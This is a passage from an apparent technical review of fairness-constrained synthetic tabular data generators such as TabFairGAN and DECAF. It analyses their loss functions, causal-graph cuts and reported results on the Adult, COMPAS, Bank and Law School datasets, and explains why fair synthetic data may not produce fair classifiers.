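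The filter for sex is weak. Chen and colleagues capped the accuracy of predicting sex from the chosen columns at 68%, but about 67.5% of their rows are men, so always guessing "man" would nearly reach the cap. The chosen columns still include marital status, although the causal studies of Adult traced most of the indirect effect of sex on income through it.

The choice of columns for COMPAS, the table of criminal defendants, is more questionable. The classifier predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and one of the generator's four real columns records whether the defendant later committed a violent offence. That column contains part of the outcome being predicted, so it could make the generated data look more useful than they would be for predicting reoffending in advance.

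In FACGAN's most useful experiment, Chen and colleagues compared a version that constrains only the generator (λ = 1, μ = 0) with versions that also constrain the classifier (λ = μ = 1). On Adult, the generator constraint alone gave the classifier a much smaller parity gap than a classifier trained on real data, but a larger true positive gap. Adding the classifier constraint reduced the parity gap further and cut the error-rate gaps significantly. The pattern was similar on COMPAS. These results support Xu and Zhang's argument with a second model and a second dataset.

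Chen and colleagues report that FACGAN was fairer overall than FairGAN+, with similar accuracy. They averaged ten training runs after discarding the best and the worst, which hides some of the instability across runs.

They also balanced the Adult data to have 11,208 high earners and 11,208 low earners. On this version, FairGAN and FairGAN+ hid sex better, but their tables matched the real data less closely and classification accuracy fell substantially. FACGAN also lost accuracy, but less than the other two. This fits the finding by Ding and colleagues that enforcing fairness lowers accuracy more when the outcome is evenly divided.

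### Using a classifier to constrain the table

FairFinGAN, which Le Quy and colleagues published in 2026, uses a classifier to make the generated table fair. They first train the classifier, a small neural network, on real data and then freeze it. A Wasserstein GAN trains normally for 150 epochs. For the last 50, the generator's loss also includes a penalty, weighted by 0.5, for any gap between groups in the frozen classifier's predictions on generated rows. One version penalizes the parity gap. The other penalizes the sum of the gaps among generated high earners and among generated low earners, as equalized odds requires.

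The penalty only covers the frozen classifier, so the test is whether the fairness carries over to classifiers that other people train. On Adult, the results for logistic regression were poor:

| | Parity gap | True positive gap | Equalized-odds gap | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real data | 0.0609 | 0.0195 | 0.0341 | 78.8% |
| FairFinGAN, parity | 0.0010 | 0.1164 | 0.1242 | 74.8% |
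| FairFinGAN, equalized odds | 0.0130 | 0.0946 | 0.0997 | 74.5% |

For one of the four classifiers, the equalized-odds version nearly tripled the gap it was meant to reduce. It more than doubled the gap for another and barely changed it for the other two. The parity version almost eliminated the parity gap for logistic regression but made its true positive gap six times larger. FairGAN had similarly increased the true positive gap.

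These figures are less reliable than those for FairGAN+. Logistic regression usually reaches about 85% on Adult, so the classifier trained on real data was already weak. Classifiers trained on the output of CTGAN, an ordinary generator, scored higher than those trained on real data, which suggests that Le Quy and colleagues tested each classifier on rows from the same table that trained it. If so, the gaps for classifiers trained on generated data were also measured on generated data.

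## TabFairGAN (2021): a penalty on the gap in positive outcomes

FairFinGAN took its two training phases, realism first and fairness second, from the earlier TabFairGAN. Amirarsalan Rajabi and Ozlem Ozmen Garibay of the University of Central Florida presented the model in *TabFairGAN* and published a journal version in 2022. It measures the parity gap in each batch of generated rows and adds it, multiplied by a weight, to the generator's loss, rather than using a discriminator that guesses people's sex. Later studies often compare against it, including *FairRR* (2024) and the benchmark *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness* (2024).

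### One generator and one critic

TabFairGAN replaces each number in a table with its rank, scaled to between 0 and 1. If someone is older than 60% of the people in the table, their age becomes about 0.6, and after generation the model turns 0.6 back into the age at that position in the real column. These ranks are spread evenly whatever the column's shape, except where many people share a value, so TabFairGAN doesn't need the mixture of bell curves that CTGAN uses for columns with several peaks.

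The generator ends in one block of outputs for each categorical column and applies the Gumbel-softmax to each block, so it doesn't need FairGAN's pre-trained autoencoder. The generator has one hidden layer and the critic has two layers. Training follows the usual procedure for a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, with four critic updates for each generator update.

FairGAN draws a person's sex before generating the rest of the row, and FairGAN+ draws both sex and income first. TabFairGAN's generator produces every column from random noise, including sex and income.

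In phase one, the generator is trained only to raise the critic's scores. In phase two, it minimises

−E[C(x, y, s)] + λ · [P(y = 1 | s = 1) − P(y = 1 | s = 0)]

where C is the critic's score, and both probabilities come from the generated batch. The bracket is the parity gap in that batch. The critic's own training doesn't change. For Adult, Rajabi and Garibay ran 170 epochs of phase one and 30 of phase two, with λ = 0.5.

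### What the penalty rewards

Rajabi and Garibay describe phase two as minimising the gap, ideally until y and s are independent, but the formula allows other results. The points below are deductions from the formula, not experimental findings.

The penalty uses the signed gap, so it keeps falling as the gap turns negative, down to −λ when every generated woman and no generated man has a high income. Only the critic counteracts this. A squared or absolute gap would be smallest at parity. *FairRR* describes the penalty as the square of the gap, but neither published version of the formula contains a square. An advantage of the signed gap is that chance errors in measuring it cancel out over many batches. A batch of 256 Adult rows has about 85 women, of whom about nine are high earners, so the measured gap varies by about five percentage points from batch to batch.

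Le Quy and colleagues reran TabFairGAN with its default settings for their FairFinGAN paper. With race as the protected attribute, the gap in Adult went from 0.104 to −0.753, a far larger disparity in the opposite direction. The signed penalty may not be the only cause, because the parity version of their own model penalizes the absolute gap and still reached −0.653. In a credit card customer dataset with age as the protected attribute, TabFairGAN moved the gap from −0.056 to −0.097, the direction in which a signed penalty would push it.

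The generator can also close the gap by changing who counts as a woman. Take 1,000 people in Adult's proportions:

| | Men | High-earning men | Women | High-earning women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real proportions | 668 | 203 (30%) | 332 | 36 (11%) |
| 65 low-earning women become high earners | 668 | 203 (30%) | 332 | 101 (30%) |
| 57 high-earning men become women | 611 | 146 (24%) | 389 | 93 (24%) |

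Both changes produce parity, and changing sex takes fewer rows. In the last line, only the sex column changes, so a classifier trained without that column would learn the same rule as before. A classifier trained on the middle line's table might learn to predict high income more often for people with values typical of women. Both tables have the same parity gap, so the gap doesn't show which change was made. Rajabi and Garibay don't report the share of women in their generated tables, which would help to show which change the generator made.

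With a perfect critic, the generator would do better to change people's sex than their income. Changing either one swaps (1, 0) for (0, 1) in the row, which moves it by a distance of √2, or about 1.41. Turning 57 high-earning men among the 1,000 people into women therefore raises the Wasserstein distance by 0.081. It also closes the gap of 0.195, which at λ = 0.5 lowers the penalty by 0.098, so the total loss falls. Turning another 57 into women would bring the gap to −0.176 and lower the penalty by a further 0.088, again more than the added distance. The ideal generator at λ = 0.5 would go well past parity. At a λ below about 0.38, even the first few changes would add more to the distance than they took off the penalty, so it would leave the gap alone.

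TabFairGAN's measured gap at λ = 0.5 was close to zero, so real training evidently doesn't reach this ideal. Thirty epochs may be too few, or the critic may estimate the distance poorly. Either way, the final gap probably depends on both λ and when phase two stops.

The penalty contains only y and s, so nothing in TabFairGAN's loss weakens the link between s and a proxy such as "husband". FairGAN's second discriminator at least takes the other columns as input.

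### Realism without the fairness term

Rajabi and Garibay first tested phase one alone on Adult, against CTGAN and its predecessor TGAN. They trained each model three times for 300 epochs on 90% of the rows, then trained three classifiers on the generated rows and scored them on the remaining 10% of the real rows. They report accuracy and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on the high earners and is zero for a classifier that finds none of them.

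| Trained on | Tree, accuracy | Tree, F1 | Logistic, accuracy | Logistic, F1 | Neural network, accuracy | Neural network, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real data | 81.1% | 0.606 | 79.8% | 0.378 | 78.0% | 0.488 |
| TabFairGAN | 78.3% | 0.544 | 79.4% | 0.239 | 77.8% | 0.405 |
| CTGAN | 77.7% | 0.482 | 79.4% | 0.232 | 78.4% | 0.305 |
| TGAN | 66.1% | 0.503 | 76.5% | 0.170 | 62.3% | 0.376 |

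TabFairGAN clearly beats TGAN on accuracy. Its only clear advantage over CTGAN is the decision tree's F1 score, where the standard deviations are 0.002 and 0.004. The neural network's F1 scores differ by 0.100 but vary by more than that between runs. Matching CTGAN with a much simpler treatment of numerical columns is a useful result.

The classifiers are weak. The logistic regression is about five points less accurate on Adult than usual. The tree trained on real rows is only five points more accurate than always predicting "low", and training it on TabFairGAN's rows instead removes more than half of that margin, even without a fairness constraint.

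### Bank, COMPAS and Law School

The fairness experiments used the Adult, COMPAS, Bank Marketing and Law School tables. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field, counted 118 articles that used Adult, 81 that used COMPAS, 19 that used Bank Marketing and 17 that used Law School.

The Bank Marketing dataset records 45,211 contacts from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign and whether each customer opened a term deposit. Rajabi and Garibay used age, split at 25, as the protected attribute. Younger customers have the higher positive rate, so closing the gap helps older ones. About 12% of customers opened a deposit, according to the class ratio in Le Quy and colleagues' dataset survey, so always predicting "no" is about 88% accurate. The dataset includes the length of the call, which is unknown until the call ends, so a classifier that uses it can't help the bank decide whom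 to phone.

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. According to *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023), scores of 1 to 4 mean low risk, 5 to 7 medium and above 7 high. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica built a dataset of people from Broward County, Florida, whom the program had assessed in 2013 or 2014.

Most studies that use COMPAS data predict whether a defendant reoffended within two years. Rajabi and Garibay instead predicted the COMPAS risk score, labelling scores of 5 and above "high chance", which combines the medium and high bands. They used race as the protected attribute and kept only Black and white defendants, leaving 16,267 rows. A classifier trained on this table learns to predict COMPAS scores, so its accuracy doesn't measure how well it predicts reoffending. Removing the gap in outcomes between the two groups is arguably easier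 to justify here than with reoffending, because the label is a disputed judgement rather than a recorded event.

The usual version of the COMPAS data also has problems. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error that left too large a share of reoffenders in the two-year data. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) reports that Bao and colleagues argue the data do not reliably record who reoffended, contain racial bias in the other columns, and lead people to read a technical benchmark as advice about criminal justice.

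The Law School dataset comes from a survey of students at 162 American law schools and includes their race, grades and law school admission test scores. Rajabi and Garibay kept 19,567 Black and white students and predicted whether a student had high first-year grades. In the version that Le Quy and colleagues describe, the outcome is passing the bar exam, so Law School results from two papers may be for different prediction tasks.

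### The repair method

Rajabi and Garibay compared TabFairGAN with the rank-based repair method of Feldman and colleagues, which moves each group's values to a common distribution. At each rank, that distribution takes the median of the groups' values, which is the midpoint when there are two groups. This requires the least total movement of any common distribution.

Users can also repair a table partially:

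new value = (1 − λ) · old value + λ · fully repaired value

In the test-score example, full repair gives both the man with 500 points and the woman with 750 a score of 625. At λ = 0.5, the man moves to 562.5 and the woman to 687.5. This λ runs from 0 to 1 and is unrelated to TabFairGAN's λ. People keep their order within their group, so a classifier can still prefer stronger candidates.

How much accuracy is lost to repair depends heavily on the table. Feldman and colleagues measured a classifier's balanced accuracy, which is one minus its balanced error rate and is 50% for guessing. Full repair lowered it from about 74% to 72% on Adult, but from about 72% to 50% on the German credit table, where the repaired columns became useless for predicting the label. Repairing Adult for sex and race together lowered accuracy about as much as whichever of the two repairs lowered it more on its own.

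The method repairs one column at a time and needs values it can rank, so Feldman and colleagues removed unordered categories, such as occupation, before their tests. Repairing columns separately can also leave combinations that reveal the group. If long hours went with high age among men and low age among women, the repaired hours and age columns would each have the same distribution for both sexes, but their joint distribution would still differ.

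### Results on the four tables

Rajabi and Garibay trained each method five times per table, then trained a decision tree on the output and tested it on held-out data. According to the journal version of *TabFairGAN*, they chose the repair level that gave the best fairness, which was nearly full repair.

| | Gap in the data | Accuracy | F1 | Gap in the tree's predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
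| Adult, real data | 0.195 | 81.6% | 0.619 | – |
| Adult, TabFairGAN | 0.009 ± 0.027 | 77.3% | 0.536 | 0.082 ± 0.038 |
| Adult, repair | 0.165 ± 0.048 | 79.3% | 0.558 | 0.121 ± 0.024 |
| Bank, real data | 0.126 | 87.9% | 0.491 | – |
| Bank, TabFairGAN | 0.001 ± 0.011 | 85.4% | 0.373 | 0.060 ± 0.056 |
| Bank, repair | 0.122 ± 0.004 | 77.6% | 0.384 | 0.050 ± 0.017 |
| COMPAS, real data | 0.258 | 90.3% | 0.914 | – |
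| COMPAS, TabFairGAN | 0.009 ± 0.102 | 86.0% | 0.876 | 0.208 ± 0.072 |
| COMPAS, repair | 0.119 ± 0.128 | 89.3% | 0.906 | 0.205 ± 0.055 |
| Law School, real data | 0.302 | 85.4% | 0.918 | – |
| Law School, TabFairGAN | 0.024 ± 0.036 | 84.7% | 0.916 | 0.153 ± 0.072 |
| Law School, repair | 0.233 ± 0.103 | 89.2% | 0.941 | 0.289 ± 0.057 |

TabFairGAN nearly eliminated the average gap in positive outcomes in the generated data for all four tables. Rajabi and Garibay count this as an advantage over the repair method, but that method changes neither the outcome nor the protected attribute, so it can't close the gap. The gap in its repaired data should match the gap in the real data. It roughly does on Bank, but on COMPAS it is half as large and varies by 0.128 between runs, so something else in the procedure must have altered the tables.

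The tree's predictions are a fairer comparison. TabFairGAN's gap is smaller on Adult and Law School, and the two methods are about equal on Bank and COMPAS. Law School is the only dataset where the difference is much larger than the spread between runs.

The dashes are a serious omission, because readers need the gap of a tree trained on real rows to judge how much either method achieved. Other experiments on Adult give a rough idea. Trees trained on real data had a gap of 0.155 in the FairGAN experiments and 0.199 in those of Le Quy and colleagues. TabFairGAN's 0.082 is therefore about half the gap of an ordinary tree, although the data its tree was trained on had almost no gap. An independent replication, *Fair Synthetic Data Does Not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models*, found that classifiers trained on such data can still be unfair.

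On COMPAS, nearly all of the gap returned, rising from 0.009 in the data to 0.208 in the predictions. Rajabi and Garibay traced this to the column for the defendant's supervision level, which correlates at 0.757 with the risk score. If officials set the supervision level from the score, as seems likely, the column is a rough copy of the original label. A tree that learns to use it will reproduce the original scores for real defendants, including their racial gap. The column probably also explains why the tree reaches 90% accuracy.

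The tree's accuracy on Adult fell by 4.3 points. Training on TabFairGAN's rows without the fairness term had already lowered it by 2.8 points, so the constraint accounts for only about 1.5. FairGAN's constraint lowered its linear classifier's accuracy by roughly the same amount. The tree is barely a point more accurate than always predicting "low", but its F1 score of 0.536 shows that it does find high earners.

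On Bank, all three trees are less accurate than always answering "no", so TabFairGAN's accuracy lead of nearly eight points over the repair method means little. The repair method also has a slightly higher F1 score. On Law School, the accuracy and F1 score of the repaired version together imply that about 86% or more of the students had the positive label, so always predicting that label would be at least as accurate as the tree trained on real data.

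### Spread between runs

TabFairGAN's gap on COMPAS averages 0.009, with a standard deviation of 0.102. The average is small partly because gaps in opposite directions cancel. A run that favours white defendants by ten points and one that favours Black defendants by the same amount average to zero. If the gaps are normally distributed with that mean and standard deviation, a typical generated table is about eight points from parity, and the same calculation for Adult gives about two points. Reporting the average size of the gap, regardless of direction, would have shown this.

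Rajabi and Garibay argue that their model is more stable than FairGAN and FairGAN+ because it trains against one critic, but they didn't run either of those models. On Adult, the standard deviation of the gap in the generated data was nearly the same, at 0.027 for TabFairGAN and 0.030 for FairGAN. The gap in a decision tree's predictions varied less with TabFairGAN (a standard deviation of 0.038, compared with 0.064 for FairGAN), but the two experiments used different trees and test sets.

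### Choosing λ

Rajabi and Garibay used a different fairness weight and schedule for each table:

| | Epochs in phase one | Epochs in phase two | λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 170 | 30 | 0.5 |
| Bank | 195 | 5 | 0.75 |
| COMPAS | 40 | 30 | 2.2 |
| Law School | 180 | 20 | 2.5 |

The TabFairGAN paper gives no rule for choosing these values. Someone with a new table would have to train the model repeatedly, measure the gap each time and pick a setting that brings it close to zero. This need for tuning would also explain why the default settings could overshoot so badly when Le Quy and colleagues switched the protected attribute from sex to race.

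To show the trade-off, Rajabi and Garibay varied λ from 0.05 to 0.7 in steps of 0.05, using Adult's schedule and five training runs per value. As λ rose, the gap in the generated data fell substantially but gradually, and the tree's loss of accuracy relative to training on real data grew slightly. With an ideal generator, the gap would stay the same at small values of λ and then jump past parity, so the gradual decline is further evidence that phase two stops before training settles.

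The sweep measured fairness only in the generated table. It shows that accuracy falls little when the gap in the data shrinks, but not how much it would fall if the gap in the classifier's predictions shrank. On COMPAS, with λ at 2.2, the tree lost 4.3 points of accuracy and its predictions still had a gap of 0.208.

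## DECAF (2021): removing causal links when sampling

TabFairGAN needs a new fairness weight for each table, and CFGAN needs a newly trained model for each fairness criterion. DECAF needs neither because it leaves fairness out of training. It learns to imitate the biased table, then removes the bias while generating new rows. Boris van Breugel, Trent Kyono, Jeroen Berrevoets and Mihaela van der Schaar designed *DECAF* (2021) to generate data "such that any downstream learner is fair", meaning any classifier that someone else trains on the generated data.

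### Cutting a link

Like CFGAN, DECAF takes a causal graph as input and gives each column its own small network. One discriminator compares whole generated rows with real ones. The training objective has no fairness term.

After training, DECAF draws each row one column at a time, following the arrows in the causal graph. To cut the arrow from sex to income, it gives the income network a value picked at random from the whole sex column instead of the row's own sex. The network's weights don't change, and the row keeps its original sex for every other purpose.

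In the invented CFGAN example, 60% of men and 20% of women are married. Suppose two-thirds of the people are men. Using a random surrogate for sex when sampling income gives every married person a 2/3 × 45% + 1/3 × 35% = 41.7% chance of a high income, and every unmarried person an 8.3% chance. As a result, 28.3% of men and 15.0% of women have high incomes, and the parity gap falls from 0.20 to 0.13. Cutting the arrow from marital status to income as well gives everyone the same 23.9% chance and closes the gap.

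Deleting the sex column before training would do slightly worse. The income network would learn from marital status alone, and since 86% of the married people are men, it would learn a rate for married people close to the men's, 43.6%. The gap would be 0.14. Van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021) also argue in their *Supplementary Material for "DECAF"* that hiding a protected attribute creates an extra correlation between its proxies and the outcome.

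DECAF removes causal links after training, so one model can serve several definitions of fairness. The supplement lists seven, each with its own rule for choosing which links to cut. Because each link is either kept or cut, DECAF can't aim for a tolerated gap between groups, such as the one the four-fifths rule allows. It also can't enforce equal opportunity, which depends on a classifier's predictions as well as the data.

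Surrogates can also create combinations of values that were absent from a network's training data. In Adult, the income network may have to generate an income for a husband whose surrogate sex is female. *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* gives this as the reason cuts can make the generated rows less realistic.

### Three notions as conditions on the graph

Fairness through unawareness requires that a classifier not use the protected attribute explicitly. It places no limit on proxies. Conditional fairness requires equal positive rates among people who share the same values r of some explanatory columns, which the analyst accepts as legitimate reasons for a difference:

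P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1, r) = P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0, r)

This must hold for every r. With no explanatory columns, conditional fairness is the same as demographic parity.

To turn these notions into cuts, DECAF uses the outcome's Markov blanket. This consists of the columns that point to the outcome, the columns it points to, and any other columns that point to those. Once a classifier knows the blanket, the remaining columns add nothing to its prediction. The rules are:

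- For demographic parity, cut the link between the outcome and every blanket column that depends on the protected attribute.
- For conditional fairness, cut the link to every blanket column that still depends on the protected attribute when the explanatory columns are known.
- For fairness through unawareness, cut any link between the protected attribute and the outcome. If both point to some third column, cut one of those two arrows as well.

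Suppose sex influences marital status, weekly work hours and income, and income also depends on marital status, hours and age. There are no other causal links, and the analyst accepts hours as an explanation for income differences between the sexes.

| Notion | Arrows into income that DECAF cuts | Arrows that remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness through unawareness | sex | marital status, hours, age |
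| Conditional fairness | sex, marital status | hours, age |
| Demographic parity | sex, marital status, hours | age |

Conditional fairness can require cutting an arrow that demographic parity would leave in place. Suppose age also influenced hours, with men and older people both tending to work longer. Among people who work 50 hours, the women would then probably be older than the men. Age would depend on sex once hours were known, so the rule for conditional fairness would cut the arrow from age too.

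### The guarantee

Van Breugel and colleagues prove that DECAF's generator reproduces the real distribution if the real data is compatible with the graph, the networks have enough capacity, and the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. They add that the result may not hold in practice because data and networks are finite.

DECAF guarantees that the best possible predictor trained on the table after the cuts satisfies the chosen fairness notion, even on the original, biased population. For demographic parity, this holds because that predictor uses only the columns still linked to income. Those columns have the same distribution for real men and real women, so the predictions do too.

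This guarantee is weaker than one covering "any downstream learner", because a real classifier only approximates the best predictor and may pick up chance patterns involving sex or its proxies. The guarantee also fails if an unrecorded cause links sex to a column that the graph treats as unrelated to sex.

### Results on Adult

For Adult, van Breugel and colleagues used the graph from Zhang and colleagues' study of direct and indirect discrimination. They trained a small neural network on each synthetic table and tested it on 2,000 real rows. Their unawareness score is the change in the classifier's predictions when they switch a person's sex and keep everything else the same.

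| Trained on | Precision | Recall | AUROC | Unawareness score | Parity gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real data | 0.920 | 0.936 | 0.807 | 0.116 | 0.180 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 0.683 | 0.914 | 0.798 | 0.120 | 0.189 |
| FairGAN | 0.681 | 0.814 | 0.766 | 0.009 | 0.097 |
| DECAF, no cuts | 0.780 | 0.920 | 0.781 | 0.152 | 0.198 |
| DECAF, sex column deleted | 0.717 | 0.839 | 0.769 | 0 | 0.044 |
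| DECAF, unawareness | 0.763 | 0.925 | 0.765 | 0.004 | 0.054 |
| DECAF, conditional fairness | 0.743 | 0.875 | 0.769 | 0.003 | 0.039 |
| DECAF, demographic parity | 0.781 | 0.881 | 0.672 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

On these figures, the conditional-fairness version matches FairGAN's AUROC with less than half the parity gap. The demographic-parity version removes the gap, but its AUROC is 0.11 lower than that of DECAF with no links removed.

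One of the table's two problems is that its rows don't seem to describe the same test data. Assuming a ranking curve of the usual shape, the real-data figures are consistent with each other only if about 80% or more of the test cases were positive. The Wasserstein GAN's precision and recall are possible only if 70% or fewer were positive.

The other is the result for unawareness, where cutting the single arrow from sex to income supposedly removed almost three-quarters of the parity gap. Zhang and colleagues had found that most of the effect of sex in Adult runs through marital status, so cutting the direct arrow should leave most of the gap.

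Later experiments fit that expectation. *Replication Study of DECAF* rewrote or added large parts of the researchers' published code, which was incomplete. The study reproduced most of the precision, recall and AUROC results on Adult. Its fairness scores broadly agreed with the original ones, but the numbers weren't comparable. In *Data Utility Improvement Experiment for DECAF*, the GitHub user lone17 built on the replication code. *Portable Causal Fairness* averaged results over DECAF and three variants, using several choices of protected attributes.

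| | Original: gap | Original: AUROC | lone17: gap | lone17: AUROC | DECAF and variants: gap | DECAF and variants: AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cuts | 0.198 | 0.781 | 0.347 | 0.729 | 0.164 | 0.770 |
| Unawareness | 0.054 | 0.765 | 0.297 | 0.732 | 0.144 | 0.762 |
| Conditional fairness | 0.039 | 0.769 | 0.041 | 0.551 | 0.036 | 0.612 |
| Demographic parity | 0.001 | 0.672 | 0.016 | 0.518 | 0.018 | 0.535 |

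The three experiments used different classifiers and data preparation, so only the changes within a column are comparable. In both reruns, the unawareness cut left more than 80% of the gap. The other two cuts nearly closed it, but they also brought the AUROC close to 0.5, the value for random guessing.

The graph explains much of this loss. For demographic parity, DECAF cuts the arrows into income from sex, education, occupation, hours, type of employer, marital status and relationship. Only age, race and native country can still influence income. In lone17's rerun, the classifier had a precision of 0.762 and a recall of 0.914. These figures fit a classifier that labels about 90% of people low earners and is right about them 76% of the time, the same as the share of low earners in the whole table. Its small parity gap is therefore weak evidence of fairness.

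Vero, Balunović and Vechev (2023), in *CuTS*, also ran the replication code with the demographic-parity cuts and trained XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the output. The classifier was 66.8% accurate on real people, with a standard deviation of 7 points, while always predicting "low" is about 75% accurate. Its parity gap was 0.08. Training on TabFairGAN's table gave better results on both measures, with 79.8% accuracy and a gap of 0.02.

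Part of DECAF's weakness comes from its GAN rather than from removing causal links. *Portable Causal Fairness* compared how often each pair of values occurs in the real and synthetic Adult tables, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). DECAF scored 0.597 before any links were removed. A diffusion model with one network per column and the same graph scored 0.103.

### Credit data with planted bias

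Nobody knows what Adult would look like without discrimination, so van Breugel and colleagues also ran a test with a bias they added themselves. In a credit table with 379 applicants, they changed each approval in one ethnic group to a refusal with probability β. They trained each generator on the altered table, then tested classifiers trained on its output against the original decisions. The results are averages over ten runs, and the AUROC covers only the affected group. ADS-GAN is another GAN for tables.

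| Trained on | Precision | Recall | AUROC | Unawareness score | Parity gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wasserstein GAN | 0.970 | 0.804 | 0.698 | 0.461 | 0.520 |
| ADS-GAN | 0.963 | 0.841 | 0.708 | 0.429 | 0.506 |
| ADS-GAN, ethnicity deleted | 0.945 | 0.880 | 0.827 | 0 | 0.413 |
| FairGAN | 0.951 | 0.663 | 0.680 | 0.474 | 0.510 |
| DECAF, no cuts | 0.954 | 0.601 | 0.713 | 0.432 | 0.511 |
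| DECAF, unawareness | 0.936 | 0.901 | 0.877 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| DECAF, demographic parity | 0.940 | 0.922 | 0.875 | 0.015 | 0.011 |

Here, removing causal links made the classifier both fairer and better at ranking applicants. This is possible because the test labels don't contain the planted bias, whereas Adult's test labels still contain the original gap. Deleting ethnicity left a large parity gap, presumably because other columns were proxies for it.

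The experiment suits DECAF unusually well because the planted bias runs along a single causal link, from ethnicity to approval, which DECAF is designed to remove. The replication study failed to reproduce the results, though its set-up was considerably different. With 379 applicants, the group in question may also be small.

Random surrogates can cause good applicants to be refused in this setting. If 30% of applicants belonged to the disadvantaged group and β were 0.8, the approval network would treat a random 30% of everyone as members and refuse most of them, so about 24% of all good applicants would be turned down because of a randomly assigned group. Van Breugel and colleagues tried giving everyone the advantaged group's value instead. This removed the direct bias as well as random surrogates did and gave better precision, but it requires knowing which group the bias harms.

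### When the graph is wrong

For the credit table, van Breugel and colleagues obtained the graph from FGES, a search algorithm, with the single constraint that nothing in the table influences age or ethnicity. They then changed this 40-arrow graph at random, removing up to 12 arrows, adding up to 25 or reversing up to 10, and ran each version ten times with β set to 0.8. Removing arrows lowered the quality of the generated data, while adding or reversing them had little effect. The unawareness cut still removed the planted bias.

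This test left out some of the most damaging errors. To hold indirect bias constant, it never added an arrow between ethnicity and a column that leads to approval, but real mistakes about proxies are often of that kind.

Another DECAF experiment simulated a hidden cause by dropping education level from both the data and the graph. DECAF still had better precision, recall and AUROC than FairGAN, but the two were about equally fair. This similar fairness is hard to reconcile with FairGAN's parity gap of 0.510 in the main credit experiment.

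As with CFGAN, the direction of an arrow can matter even when the data can't determine it. The marriage example has an arrow from marital status to income, and a graph with that arrow reversed fits the data equally well. Van Breugel and colleagues point out that DECAF can learn the distribution from any such equivalent graph, but the two graphs give different tables after the unawareness cut. In the original graph, the cut left a parity gap of 0.13 in the generated data. In the reversed graph, sex is the income network's only input, so cutting the arrow from sex to income gives men and women the same income rate and leaves no gap.

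The same ambiguity arises in Adult. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) ran the GES search algorithm on it and got a graph with some undirected links, which fits at least two fully directed graphs. Different search algorithms also produce different graphs of Adult. Zanna and Sano counted 32 indirect paths from age, sex and race to income in the PC algorithm's graph and 5 in the GES graph. DECAF users who started from different graphs could therefore cut quite different links. *Portable Causal Fairness* used a single hand-drawn graph of each dataset for DECAF and its variants, so its results don't measure how much the choice of graph matters.

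## Why fair data can still give unfair classifiers (2022 to 2024)

The argument for fixing the data is that a classifier learns its bias from the table, so a table without the bias should give a classifier without it. MOSTLY AI, which sells software for generating synthetic data, wrote in 2021 that models trained on fair synthetic data "will be fair by design". Tech Brew's *Synthetic data can help create less biased data sets* (2022) attributes the post to co-founder Michael Platzer and expresses doubt about the claim.

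Tiwald, Ebert and Soukup (2021), in *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data*, found some evidence that fair synthetic data can give fair classifiers. They trained income classifiers on 50 bias-corrected synthetic tables and tested them on real rows. The classifiers gave men and women nearly the same distribution of scores. Average accuracy was 84.1%, compared with 85.5% for training on real data, and the F1 score fell further, from 0.670 to 0.598. TabFairGAN had the opposite result on the COMPAS data, where almost all of the racial gap it removed from the data came back in a decision tree's predictions.

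### A replication of TabFairGAN

In *Fair Synthetic Data Does Not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2022, Yam Eitan, Nathan Cavaglione, Michael Arbel and Samuel Cohen reproduced some of TabFairGAN's results. They then compared the parity gap in the synthetic data with the gap in a classifier's predictions on real data, a comparison the original λ sweep had left out.

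Over most of the range between accurate and fair settings, the synthetic data came close to parity, but the classifier trained on it remained unfair to real people. The two gaps were similar only at the extremes. With a very small penalty, neither the synthetic data nor the classifier was fair. With a very large one, the generator collapsed and gave nearly everyone the most frequent outcome. In Adult, that would produce a table in which nearly everyone is a low earner, and a classifier trained on it would predict "low" for everyone and so have no gap.

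A classifier can have a small gap between groups because it gives nearly everyone the same label. In *Imposing Fairness Constraints in Synthetic Data Generation*, Abroshan, Elliott and Khalili (2024) trained a logistic regression on FairGAN's version of Adult and measured a gap of only 0.029 on real people. The classifier's precision of 0.771 and recall of 0.993 are consistent with labeling more than 95% of people as low earners.

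Fairness sometimes transfers from the data to the classifier, as it did when Vero and colleagues trained XGBoost on a TabFairGAN table, but the replication shows that users can't count on this.

### A proxy that still works

*Beyond Privacy* (van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2023) illustrates the failure with a copy of the real data in which only the protected attribute is random, much like FairGAN's naive baselines.

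Invented numbers make the mechanism easier to follow. Suppose there are 100 men and 100 women, and everyone who works full-time has a high income while nobody else does. Only four types of row exist:

| | Real table | Synthetic table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Man, full-time, high income | 60 | 40 |
| Man, part-time, low income | 40 | 60 |
| Woman, full-time, high income | 20 | 40 |
| Woman, part-time, low income | 80 | 60 |

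The parity gap is 0.40 in the real table and zero in the synthetic table, where 40% of each sex have high incomes. But both tables contain 80 full-time high earners and 120 part-time low earners, so a classifier that doesn't see sex learns from either one that full-time workers have high incomes. That rule produces no gap on the synthetic rows, but on real people it selects 60% of the men and 20% of the women, which is the original gap of 0.40.

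Changing people's incomes instead of their sex doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the generator keeps every real row but changes the incomes of 40 of the 80 part-time women from low to high. Now 60% of each sex have high incomes. Of the 120 part-time workers of both sexes, 40 have high incomes, so a classifier without the sex column gives part-time workers a score of 1/3 and full-time workers a score of 1. With a cut-off of one half, it makes the same decisions as before. The gap in average scores between men and women shrinks, but only to 0.27.

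### Conditions for transfer

Let x stand for all the columns except sex and income, and let f(x) be the share of high earners among synthetic rows with those values. A classifier that learns this share perfectly, without seeing sex, gives real men and real women average scores that differ by

gap = Σ f(x) · [P(x | man) − P(x | woman)]

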